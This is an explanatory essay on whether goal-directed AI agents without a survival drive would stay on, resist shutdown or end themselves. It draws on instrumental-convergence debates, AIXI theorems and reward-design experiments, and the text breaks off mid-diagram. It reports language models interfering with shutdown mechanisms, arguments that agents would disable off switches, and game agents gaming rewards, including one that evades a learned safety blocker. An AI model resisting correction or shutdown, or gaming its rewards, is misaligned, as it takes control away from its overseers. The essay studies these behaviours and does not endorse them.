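# Whether a self-improving AI with no built-in survival drive would shut itself down

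## The claim, and three things it can mean

Self-shutdown occurs when an AI system chooses to end its own operation without being told to. Whether a very capable machine would do this is a question in the theory of artificial agents. It usually comes up in reply to a better-known worry, that such a machine would refuse to let people switch it off. The argument is that evolution made people fear death, because ancestors who did not mind dying left fewer descendants. A computer program has no such history. On this view, unless somebody gives the machine a survival drive (a goal of continuing to exist for its own sake), it has no reason to continue and might as well stop.

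The doubt is strongest about machines that can rewrite themselves. A system self-improves when it makes itself more capable, by changing its own program or by building a better version, as when a coding system speeds up its own search routine. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) describes the standard account, which he disputes: an AI able to improve itself would do so, since more capability helps with nearly any goal, and each round would make the next possible until nobody could control the result. But a machine that could change anything about itself might not still care about the goal it started with. Some people imagine it choosing its own interests, and ask why continuing to exist would be one of them. If it has nothing like emotions, it is unclear what would make any option good or bad for it. If it does have them, the bad feelings might outweigh the good, as they have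 for many brilliant people.

A system can pursue a goal without having feelings, as a route planner does when it finds the shortest road. The remaining question is whether pursuing a goal gives a machine a reason to keep running if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

### LeCun and Boudry

The most prominent defender of the biological argument is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Brown's *When the Singularity Comes, Will A.I. Fear Death?* reports a talk LeCun gave at New York University while he led AI research at Facebook. He said that AI systems will not care about getting switched off because they lack the human instinct for self-preservation.

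LeCun gives a fuller version in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. This ability does not supply the goal. In animals, natural selection supplied it by wiring survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through selection and so never needed a survival instinct, which leaves their intelligence free to serve whatever goals people set. This is a good argument against the idea that a survival drive would arise by itself. It does not address whether a machine would shut itself down, and it does not rule out reasons other than instinct for a machine to prefer to stay on.

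Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, pressed the second point in the public exchange that followed, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on until it has fetched it. LeCun gave five answers. Once the coffee arrives, the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Any competent designer would include a way to add terms to the objective later. Any machine remains vulnerable to physical attack. And a second machine, built only to neutralise the bad one, would win if it had similar computing power.

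Only the remark about the delivered coffee concerns what the robot would prefer, and in it LeCun concedes Russell's point for as long as the errand lasts. The other four are about competent designers and strong defences. LeCun also held that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, and offered orangutans as evidence, since they are intelligent and do not seek to dominate. That seems beside the point here, because an orangutan that does not seek to dominate others still flees from a tiger.

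*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun remains confident. Yet his own proposal for autonomous machines includes an "Intrinsic Cost" module that works roughly like innate drives. A critic argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that such a module, built as he sketches it, would probably give the machine a motive to escape human control. Whether a machine has drives then depends on what its builders put into that module and whether they get it right.

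The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the same case at greater length in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (March 2026), which the website Human Progress carries in full as *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*. HAL is the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew to avoid disconnection and then pleads for its life. Boudry thinks viewers find HAL believable because every goal-seeking creature they had met before was a product of natural selection. He contrasts HAL with chess engines, which "want" to win in a loose sense but don't resist when someone unplugs them one move before mate. A chess engine's goal covers only one game, perhaps only one move.

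He allows exceptions. Robots that fought for survival in an unsupervised tournament would develop a survival drive, and so might programs that escaped and copied themselves. In other cases, he compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, where people decide which variants reproduce. He first made this argument with a co-author in *The Selfish Machine*.

Much of the rest of the essay is advice to designers. They should write goals that hold only while the system is running and always yield to further instructions, and they should make an AI indifferent to being shut down by authorised people. This may well be sound engineering, but if designers have to write the indifference in, the absence of an evolved instinct was not enough to produce it.

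### The terms

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to their expected results. For example, a delivery robot might compare two streets and take the one it expects to be faster. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and designers build or train the agent to earn a large total over time. The robot might get one point per parcel. A *final goal* is something the agent wants for its own sake, such as parcels reaching their addresses. A *utility function* expresses that goal in numbers. "Wants" here means only that the agent ranks some outcomes above others and acts on the ranking. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something only because it serves a final goal. The robot has an instrumental reason to recharge, because it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery.

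A survival drive is a final goal, which is different from an instrumental reason to stay on, but people often use one name for both in public arguments. The economist James Miller told Brown that an AI's "fear of death" would lead it to kill people, but the reason he gave was instrumental: humans use energy the machine needs for its job. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, separates the two in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He expects an AI that nobody told to survive to work out for itself that it must survive to do what people asked. Hinton could be right that such an AI would try to stay on even if LeCun and Boudry are entirely right about the survival drive.

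### Three conclusions

From the premise that evolution did not make the machine, people draw three conclusions, often in one breath:

1. The agent has no survival drive.
2. The agent will not resist when someone else switches it off.
3. The agent will switch itself off.

A thermostat example shows how the three meanings differ. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed with Brown a thermostat that learns to keep a house at the perfect temperature and has no other goal. It will estimate that it is less likely to reach its goal if somebody turns it off, and so, Armstrong says, it "will prefer to avoid that". If it could lock its own control panel, it would have a reason to do so. The thermostat has no survival drive, yet it may well resist shutdown and has no reason to shut itself down.

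Boudry's chess engine has no survival drive either, and it does not resist being shut down. But it does not shut itself down. It keeps computing moves until the game ends or somebody closes the program.

The comments under the Human Progress newsletter include an example of a machine that does end itself. A reader had argued that any AI with a body, moving about in the real world, would have to preserve itself or it would break. Boudry replied with the example of a killer drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up, and asked where its survival instinct was. The reader answered that the drone still has to stay intact until it reaches the target. Both have a point. The example also shows that the drone destroys itself because doing so serves its goal. With neither a goal nor a survival drive, it would stay on its launcher. And an agent that will end itself at noon may have good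 reason to evade anyone who tries to stop it at eleven.

A second dispute in the same comments involves the same distinction. Boudry had written that today's language models are completely indifferent to shutdown, and a reader cited experiments in which some of them interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Boudry replied that the behaviour changed with the wording of the prompt and so revealed no stable drive to stay alive. The reader agreed about the drive, but pointed out that a model which sometimes blocks its own shutdown is not always indifferent to it. They disagreed less than it seemed, because Boudry was defending the claim that the models have no stable survival drive, while the reader was disputing the claim that they are completely indifferent to shutdown.

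Neither LeCun nor Boudry asserts the third conclusion, that the machine would turn itself off. They say that a well-made machine will let people turn it off. The third conclusion comes from the looser version of the argument, and much of its appeal comes from the phrase "nothing keeps it running".

An animal with no built-in survival drive would probably not live long. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, as reported in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, points out that even a resting rabbit is constantly breathing, digesting, regulating its temperature and repairing tissue, and that it would die if this work stopped. He adds that natural selection did not give individual rabbits an instruction to stay alive, so the step from evolution to a *wish* to survive is less direct than the argument assumes. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told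 Quanta Magazine that a machine that cared about existing for its own sake would need a body whose parts depend on one another and that must keep acting to hold itself together. Present language models have no such body.

If he is right, a program does not have to do anything to continue. Electricity and an operator keep it running until something stops it. An animal dies if it gives up all effort, but a program with no preference either way stays on, because switching itself off is an act it would need a reason to take.

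### Comparing on with off

A goal-directed agent shuts itself down when the expected value of the world with it off exceeds the expected value of the world with it on. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability and judged by the agent's own values. The expected value of staying on assumes the agent follows the best plan it can find that keeps it running. The expected value of shutting down is its post-shutdown value, which is the value it assigns to everything that happens after it stops.

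Write G(on) and G(off) for how well the agent expects its ordinary goals to fare in each case, and *s* for the extra value that a survival drive, if there is one, places on being on. The agent shuts itself down when

G(off) > G(on) + *s*.

If a machine has no survival drive, *s* is zero. That removes one term from the right-hand side, but it doesn't determine which of the other two is larger.

Suppose a delivery robot cares only about how many parcels arrive today, whoever carries them. If it shuts down, a slower robot takes over and delivers 25. If it stays on, it expects to deliver 30, so it stays on even though it has no survival drive. If it develops a fault and expects to deliver only 20, it shuts itself down. A survival drive that valued staying on as much as ten parcels would keep the faulty robot running, because 20 plus 10 is more than 25, even though it would expect five fewer parcels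 to arrive. If the robot had no survival drive and expected 25 parcels to arrive either way, it would be indifferent to shutdown, meaning it would rank staying on and shutting down equally.

The essay *Stopping Superintelligence* treats the problem this way, as one of giving the off state a higher utility than the alternative. Its author thinks that building a superintelligent machine that switches itself off at a set time is a reasonably tractable engineering problem.

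Resistance needs a further step, because resisting can fail and can be expensive. Let V(on) and V(off) be the full values of the two outcomes, with any survival drive included. If resistance succeeds with probability *p* and costs the agent *c* whether or not it succeeds, then resisting beats complying when

*p* × (V(on) − V(off)) > *c*.

Zador objected to Russell in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that a robot which attacks people runs a considerable risk of retaliation. That risk raises *c* and lowers *p*, which may well be enough to make the robot comply, but it doesn't change the gap between V(on) and V(off). A robot that complies may therefore still value staying on far more than shutting down, so we can't infer from its compliance that it is indifferent between the two.

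The comparison applies only to systems that rank outcomes. In the Human Progress text, Boudry also imagines an intelligence with no overarching ends, one that understands but strives for nothing. Such a system has no values to compare, so whoever controls the switch decides whether it is on or off. The indifferent agent values staying on and shutting down equally, so a very small change to either value, such as a charge for the electricity it uses or a fraction of a point for one more parcel, gives it a reason to choose.

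## How the value given to being off decides the matter for reward-driven agents

Comparing on with off requires a value for G(off). The delivery robot could count the parcels that a slower machine would deliver in its place, but an agent that wants only its own reward has nothing to count, because it receives no reward once it is off. If the designers don't choose a value for G(off), it defaults to zero. Whether zero is good or bad then depends on what the agent would have received by staying on.

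Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, if being off counts as zero reward, an idealised agent with no survival drive avoids death when its other rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative.

### AIXI

The paper's main subject is AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reward maximiser, which Hutter had set out in an earlier book. In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action and then receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. Its history is everything it has done and received so far, and its *policy* is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action.

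The value of a policy is the total reward the agent expects from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each step counts γ times as much as the step before (γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1), the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and a constant reward of r at every step, forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ).

AIXI does not know which world it is in. It considers roughly every world that a computer program could simulate, and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As percepts arrive, it shifts weight towards the worlds that predicted them. It then picks the action with the highest expected value across all the worlds. Martin and colleagues also study AIμ, a simpler agent that knows from the start how its world works. Because AIμ has nothing to learn, it shows more clearly how the reward values alone affect the choice.

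### Death as the end of percepts

Some of the programs AIXI considers get stuck and never produce another percept. No general method can identify all of these in advance (this is the *halting problem*), so AIXI has to leave them in, and the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1. Suppose that after a certain action, a world gives probability 0.6 to seeing a green light and 0.3 to seeing a red one, and no other percept is possible. These add up to 0.9, so 0.1 is missing.

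Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies at that step. By death they mean that the agent sees no more percepts and so takes no more actions, because its policy needs a history ending in a percept before it can return an action. This definition can describe any pattern of risks an agent might face over time, given the right amounts of missing probability.

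A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent enters and can never leave. Whatever the agent does there, it receives the same percept at every later step. It can't use the observation in that percept, so only the reward affects the value it gives to being shut down. A planning agent calculates that value by adding up the reward over all future steps.

The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises reward, provided that the reward in the permanent state is zero. The proof starts from any world with missing probability and constructs a second world with one extra percept, the death percept, whose reward is zero. At each step, the death percept's probability equals the probability missing from the original world, and once it has occurred, it occurs at every later step. Every other percept keeps its original probability.

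A policy's value in the twin is a sum over possible futures, which can be split into the steps at which the agent is alive and the steps at which it is dead. While the agent is alive, the probabilities and rewards are the same as in the original. Once it is dead, every reward is 0, so those steps add nothing to the sum. Every policy therefore has the same value in both worlds, and the agent behaves the same way in both.

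The agent acts as if someone had told it that death is worth exactly zero, although its design contains no such instruction. It doesn't need an explicit concept of death. Martin and colleagues point this out because designers could inspect such an agent and find nothing that refers to dying, even though the agent takes its own death into account when it plans.

### Positive and negative rewards

Their Theorem 7 shows that AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death if its rewards are bounded and never negative, and at least one available action has a nonzero value. Without that last condition, all actions would be worth 0 and there would be nothing to decide. The fatal action is worth 0 because no reward can follow it. Since no reward is negative, an action with a nonzero value must be worth more than 0, so AIμ prefers it to the fatal one.

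Theorem 8 covers the opposite case, in which all rewards are negative. If some available action leads to certain, immediate death, AIμ takes such an action, because a fatal action is still worth 0 and every alternative is worth less than 0.

These results cover only death that is certain and immediate. An agent with positive rewards may still gamble with its existence. Suppose it can safely earn 0.2 per step, which is worth 2 at a discount of 0.9. It could instead take an action with a 50% chance of killing it and a 50% chance of letting it earn 1 per step afterwards. The gamble is worth half of 10, or 5, so the agent takes it. A person with a strong fear of death might well refuse, but AIμ has no such fear and seeks only more reward, which usually requires it to be running.

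Martin and colleagues write that the range of rewards sets the strength of an agent's "self-preservation drive". In this report's terms, this is an instrumental reason to stay on, not a survival drive. AIμ maximizes reward in both theorems, and it tries to stay on only if doing so brings more than the zero reward it gets for being off.

### Subtracting a constant from every reward

It is surprising that the sign of the rewards matters. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents trained on rewards, adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best. If every plan runs for the same number of steps, the constant changes every plan's total by the same amount.

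Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how an agent ranks plans of equal length, but it can change how the agent ranks shutdown, because plans that end early collect the constant fewer times. Similarly, if a teacher records a zero for an absent pupil and everyone who sat the exam scored between 40 and 90, the absent pupil ranks last. If the teacher then subtracts 100 marks from everyone who sat the exam, their order stays the same, but the absent pupil ranks first.

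Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.2 at every step while it runs, and its discount factor is 0.9. Staying on is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 and being off is worth 0, so the agent stays on. If we subtract 1 from each reward it receives while running, it gets −0.8 a step, and staying on is worth −8. Being off is still worth 0, so the agent shuts itself down. If we also subtract 1 from the reward after shutdown, every step spent off counts as −1. Being off is then worth −10, which is worse than −8, so the agent stays on again.

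| Rewards | Value of staying on | Value of being off | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a step while on, 0 while off | 2 | 0 | stays on |
| −0.8 a step while on, 0 while off | −8 | 0 | shuts itself down |
| −0.8 a step while on, −1 while off | −8 | −10 | stays on |

The agent's task is the same in every row. The gap between on and off is 2 in both the first and last rows, because in the last row the constant shifts both values equally. (Martin and colleagues also divide every value by the sum of the discount weights, which here makes the figures ten times smaller without changing their order.) If being off keeps its default value of zero, replacing rewards between 0 and 1 with rewards between −1 and 0 turns being off from AIμ's worst possible outcome into its best. A designer might easily mistake this for only a change of units.

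When rewards are constant, as in the table, the discount doesn't affect the choice, and the agent compares what it gets per step while on with what it gets per step while off. The discount does matter in most tasks, because they mix negative and positive rewards. Neither theorem covers these cases, but the sum still does. Suppose an agent loses 1 at every step for a while and then earns 1 at every step forever, and being off is worth 0. At a discount of 0.9, the agent will stay on through six losing steps but prefers to shut down if there are seven. At a discount of 0.99, it will stay on through 68. Two agents with the same rewards and the same default zero can therefore make opposite choices because one gives more weight to the distant future.

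An agent as simple as the one in the table shuts itself down or keeps running depending on whether its designers made its rewards positive or negative and what value they assigned to the time after shutdown. We can't infer either from the agent's lack of an evolved survival instinct.

### Rewards that only relieve discomfort

A reward can be a treat or the end of something unwelcome. An agent that seeks treats has an obvious reason to stay on. But a system might instead have an itch that stops when it presses a button. It may work very hard to reach the button, and may prevent others from moving it, without any wish to go on existing. Its goal is the absence of the itch, and there is no itch when the system is off.

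The system gets −1 for each step with the itch and 0 for each step without it. Its best possible life is worth 0, the same as being off. With a perfect and permanent remedy, it is indifferent to shutdown, but if the itch comes back even occasionally, being off is strictly better. An agent like this can work just as hard as one that collects treats, so we can't tell from an agent's effort whether it has a reason to stay on.

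The example depends on counting a switched-off system as free of the itch. If the designers instead gave the system the goal "press the button as often as possible", being off would mean fewer presses, so it would have a reason to keep running. The two goals may well lead to the same behaviour on an ordinary day and differ only when shutdown is an option.

### What surviving does to AIXI's beliefs

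AIμ is given the true probability of dying in its environment, but AIXI has to estimate it from experience. Martin and colleagues show that this estimate is biased toward safety, because AIXI can never experience its own death.

Theorem 10 compares AIXI's belief in a risky world with its belief in a safe version of that world, where the agent never dies and the surviving percepts keep their relative probabilities. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it, its belief shifts toward the safe version, which assigned a higher probability to what just happened. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from its own death. The ratio of belief in the risky world to belief in the safe one therefore never rises.

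Suppose the true risk of death is 10 percent at every step, and AIXI starts out believing equally in the risky version and the safe one. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the risky version by 0.9. After 20 steps those odds have fallen to about 0.12, so AIXI is nearly 90 percent sure (between these two versions) that it is in no danger, even though its risk of dying at the next step is still 10 percent.

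Theorem 11 shows that if a computer could simulate the true world, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death, along the path it actually follows, goes to zero over time, whatever the real risk is. The estimate also goes to zero in a world that really is safe, where zero is correct. The proof relies on AIXI's particular way of weighting simple worlds, so it does not apply to every agent that learns from a mixture of hypotheses.

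AIXI does not conclude from this that it is immortal. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either walk on safely or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so its experience is the same whether or not the cliff is deadly, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it. It becomes confident that risks are harmless only by taking and surviving them.

Suppose an AIXI with negative rewards tries to end its operation by a method that works half the time. Each failed attempt halves the odds it gives to the method working half the time rather than never. After several failures it may give up on that method, having learned from a biased sample. An AIXI with positive rewards instead grows bolder, because it has stopped allowing for a danger that is still there.

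Human observers face a milder form of the same bias. The machines we see running are the ones that have not switched themselves off, so we would tend to meet agents that stay on even if many designs shut themselves down. The effect is weaker for software than for animals because an operator can restart a stopped program.

Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people actually build may behave differently from AIXI and AIμ, which are incomputable, meaning that no real computer could run them. They also say that the missing probabilities make their agents unusually dependent on the range of rewards. If designers gave an agent an explicit off state and shifted its reward along with all the others, the agent's decision would not change. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device, but their proofs apply only to perfect planners, and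 trained systems are not perfect planners.

### Game agents that die on purpose

Researchers train many agents on old video games, where the score is the reward and the agent can lose lives. These agents don't usually plan ahead. They try actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent can therefore learn to seek or avoid the end of a game, as Martin and colleagues found in theory for AIμ, even if it doesn't represent what an end is.

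In the game *Road Runner*, a bird runs from a coyote and earns points for eating seed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trick that agents learn, which Bellemare and colleagues had reported the year before. The agent lets the coyote kill it at a precise moment near the end of the first level, and the game makes it repeat part of that level. Dying raises its score because it earns more there than it would on the second level, which is harder and takes a long time to master.

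To stop this, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the game for the first four and a half hours of training and block any move that was about to get the bird killed on the first level. They then trained a second network to imitate the person and take over the blocking. An early version worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new way to die. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, in a position that looked different from most of the examples the blocking network had learned from. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples, and after retraining the rate fell by a factor of 20, to one death in 10,000 frames.

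This is not self-shutdown, because the agent keeps receiving percepts and rewards after the bird dies, and it lets the bird die in order to receive more of them. In the comparison, what comes after death had a high value because the game supplied another round of easy points. The case does show that training can teach an agent to bring about its own "death", and to get past an obstacle on the way, if doing so earns more reward.

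The same experiments also show that a trained agent can act against its reward incentives. As an alternative to blocking, Saunders and colleagues gave the agent a penalty for dying that was larger than anything it could earn in an episode (one run of the game). A perfect planner would never accept that trade. The trained agents died much less often than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped entirely, and in *Road Runner* they sometimes went through periods of dying quickly and taking enormous losses. In *Pong*, where the forbidden act was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, the researchers attributed the problem to forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the penalty, it no longer experienced it, gradually forgot what it had learned, and had to make the mistake again to relearn it. So when a trained agent ends its own episode, we can't assume that was its best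 option.

### Agents that avoid a boring restart

An agent can also have reason to avoid a restart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 games and simulated environments without giving them the score. The agents were rewarded only for surprise. A network predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent's reward grew with the prediction error.

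The way a game signals its end can spoil an experiment. If an agent gets +1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it dies, it will play some games very well with no other information about them. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, staying alive for a long time is enough to get a high score. If the rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the episode as fast as it can. Theorems 7 and 8 predict the same pattern for an ideal agent.

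The surprise reward measures the size of an error, so it is never negative. An agent that received this reward while alive and zero after death would have had a reason to survive whether or not it was curious. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. Death then became an event like any other, and the agent had a reason to avoid it only if what followed was predictable.

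Dying usually brought the agents little reward, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times and could predict well. They therefore learned to avoid dying. In *Breakout*, they kept the ball in play because a half-broken wall is less predictable than the fresh one that appears after the last life is lost, and they scored points as a by-product.

The agent had no survival drive, no score to earn and no penalty for death, yet it learned to protect its life in the game. Staying alive was valuable to it only because the present was interesting and restarting was tedious. If the game had restarted each time in a new and stranger world, the agent would presumably have learned from the same reward to die as often as possible.

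### The zero at the end of an episode

The default zero caused a practical problem for researchers in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns a task by copying an expert instead of from a hand-written reward. In one common method, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. It gives each move a number D between 0 and 1. In the convention used here, a higher D means that the move looks more like the expert's, and the agent earns more reward for it.

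Engineers had two popular formulas for turning D into a reward: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log(D), which is never positive. Both give higher rewards for better imitation, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that they are not interchangeable, because the usual software gives zero reward once an episode is over.

They illustrate the problem with a world of three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead go to the middle, step back to the start, return to the middle and then go to the goal. Under the positive formula, each move from start to middle earns about 0.3, the move to the goal about 0.48, and the step back almost nothing. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent earns more by delaying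 the goal than by copying the expert as intended. Ng, Harada and Russell (the Russell of the coffee robot example) described such loops in 1999.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed this even more clearly in an experiment with a simulated hopping robot. They used an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step until the episode ended. The agent saw no expert and had no information about the task, but it still reached about a third of the expert's score because it collected more reward the longer it kept going. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the first row of the table, where a constant positive reward and a zero at the end were enough to make staying on the better choice.

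The opposite happens when rewards are negative. A third formula, log(D) − log(1 − D), can give rewards of either sign. Early in training, the agent imitates poorly and the discriminator identifies it easily, so most of its rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents at this stage commonly learn to end the episode early instead of learning to imitate, because further steps lower their total reward and ending the episode does not.

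Their solution was to stop treating the end as worth zero. The discriminator also learns a reward for the state after the episode, by looking at whether the expert's episodes end there and the agent's do not. If the expert hurries to finish, reaching the end becomes attractive, and if the expert keeps going, it doesn't. The final step then carries the value

r(last step) + γ × r(after the end)/(1 − γ),

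which has the same form as the −10 in the third row of the table, a reward that accumulates for as long as the agent is off. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. With the positive formula and the default zero, the agent failed completely, even after 600 demonstrations. With a learned value for the end it picked up the task quickly from human demonstrations.

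Later work named the two failures and found limits to the remedy. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to drag an episode out *survival bias* and the tendency to cut it short *termination bias*, and traces both to the unstated assumption that the end is worth zero. It also points out that a single learned value for the end is too coarse when an episode can end in several ways. For example, if finishing a job and falling over both end the episode, a robot that can't tell them apart may not learn which one to aim for. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that engineers have to wrap each environment in extra code so that the state after the end exists for the agent.

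That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because assigning zero to being off already gave the agent an incentive to stay on when the rest of its reward was positive and to shut down when it was negative. In each of these cases, the designers had not intended to create either incentive.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

The best-known example of an agent that ends its own game comes from China, where it became a popular joke. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, by Jeff Ding, summarises an article about it from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan. In a simple hunting game, an AI wolf got 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for running into a rock, which killed it. To make the wolf hurry, the designers also took off 0.1 points for every second that passed without a catch. They trained it for 20,000 rounds and found that it was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to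 run into the rock instead.

A wolf that crashes at once loses 1 point, the same as it would lose in ten seconds of failed chasing. If a chase takes 20 seconds, the wolf loses 2 points for the time. A one in ten chance of catching a sheep worth 10 points adds 1 point on average, so the chase scores 1 − 2 = −1, the same as crashing. A wolf with a lower chance of a catch does better by crashing, and one with a higher chance does better by chasing.

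Many readers saw themselves in the wolf, and people on Chinese social media compared it to tired young workers who give up on promotions they will never get. The calculation is similar in both cases, but the wolf did not need to feel weary to give up.

Others blamed the designers for the scoring. One designer, who goes by Sdust, thought the main problem was too little training. When the team trained the wolf for longer, it did learn to catch sheep. Both explanations are probably right. The time penalty made an early death the better choice for a wolf that could not hunt, and further training taught it to hunt under the same scoring. This took some luck, since a wolf that crashes at once gets very little practice at hunting and might have gone on crashing. By the end, the wolf could expect to gain more by staying alive, while the penalty for dying and the zero that followed it were unchanged.

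## Why almost any goal gives a reason to keep running

Once the AI wolf had learned to hunt, it had a reason to stay alive beyond the one point it lost by crashing, because a dead wolf catches no sheep. Goals outside games often work the same way. An agent that wants parcels delivered or chess games won can usually do more about it while it is running. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

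1. The agent has a goal about the future.
2. It expects its own work to advance that goal.
3. It understands that being off would end that work.
4. Staying on costs the goal less than it gains.

The agent therefore has a reason to stay on. None of the premises involves fear, instinct or evolution. Together they imply that G(on) is greater than G(off) even when *s*, the value of a survival drive, is zero.

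Suppose a robot's only goal is to raise money for a hospital. It raises £100 a day, and the hospital pays £30 a day for the robot's electricity. If the robot stops, the hospital loses £70 a day, so the robot has a reason to continue even though it places no value on its own existence. If the electricity cost £120 a day, the fourth premise would fail, and the same goal would give the robot a reason to stop.

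### The chess robot, the tax return and the coffee

The computer scientist Omohundro made the argument well known in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the reasoning in terms of expected utility. The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which it is unplugged has very low utility. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore adopt the subgoal of staying plugged in.

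*Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls such tendencies *drives*, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The word can mislead, because the chess robot doesn't value its existence for its own sake.

Omohundro also argues for the first premise, which most later writers assume. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk, he describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using time and energy without getting anywhere better by its own standards. Other agents can exploit such inconsistencies, so competition tends to remove them. A self-improving system would look for its own inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. He concludes that almost every sufficiently powerful system will end up maximising a clearly defined utility function, however its designers built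 it.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more cautious claim. He calls a means *convergent* if it would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He counts survival as convergent for agents whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Under a fairly wide range of conditions, he says, such agents would care about their survival "to some degree" even if they placed no final value on it. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that takes willpower to resist. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although most people have good reason to do it. The comparison fits shutdown well, since people would stop filing their taxes if they no longer had a reason to.

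Bostrom also considers survival a less basic means to an AI's goal than preserving the goal itself, because a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to keep running.

Russell's coffee robot has a much smaller goal. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell uses it to answer people who suggest leaving out "human" goals such as self-preservation. Death is not bad in itself for the robot, but a dead robot can't easily fetch coffee. One errand is therefore enough to satisfy the first premise, though, as LeCun pointed out, the reason to keep running lasts only as long as the errand.

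Russell takes Omohundro's argument to show that a superintelligent machine will take steps to disable its off switch. The four premises don't support a conclusion that strong, because trying to disable a switch can fail and can have downsides. Bostrom's version, that many agents would have some reason to survive, is the easiest of the three to defend.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to turn these arguments into mathematics. They say that a machine that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has a strong incentive to preserve itself, if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it. That condition is the second premise, which can be false.

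Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and picks an action for each. Some actions are available only if it has put enough resources in that region. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it follows the feasible plan with the highest utility.

Suppose the agent cares about a factory and not at all about a nearby desert. Its plan for the factory leaves the desert untouched and some energy unused. It could use the spare energy to build solar panels in the desert, which would eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a *cheap lunch*, and they prove that adding it to the plan never lowers the agent's utility. If the extra energy allows a better outcome at the factory, utility goes up. The agent's indifference to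 the desert therefore gives it no reason to leave the desert alone.

Nobody can switch off the agent in this model, because it stands outside the regions it acts on. Each plan ends with an action called HALT, which needs no resources. But the reasoning about resources also applies to shutdown. A running agent can choose to do nothing, as a switched-off agent does, or it can act. If idling is as good for its goal as being off, it can't do worse by staying on.

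Idling isn't always as good as being shut down, though. The fundraising robot uses electricity even when it raises nothing, and a guard dog robot might frighten visitors just by standing in the hall.

### Counting the rewards that favour shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* how many possible rewards would make staying on the best choice for an agent. They wanted to settle whether the worry about power-seeking machines came only from treating machines like people, a view for which they cite LeCun and Zador's article.

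Imagine a robot in a hallway with four exits:

```
hallway ──┬── shutdown
          ├── library
          ├── garden
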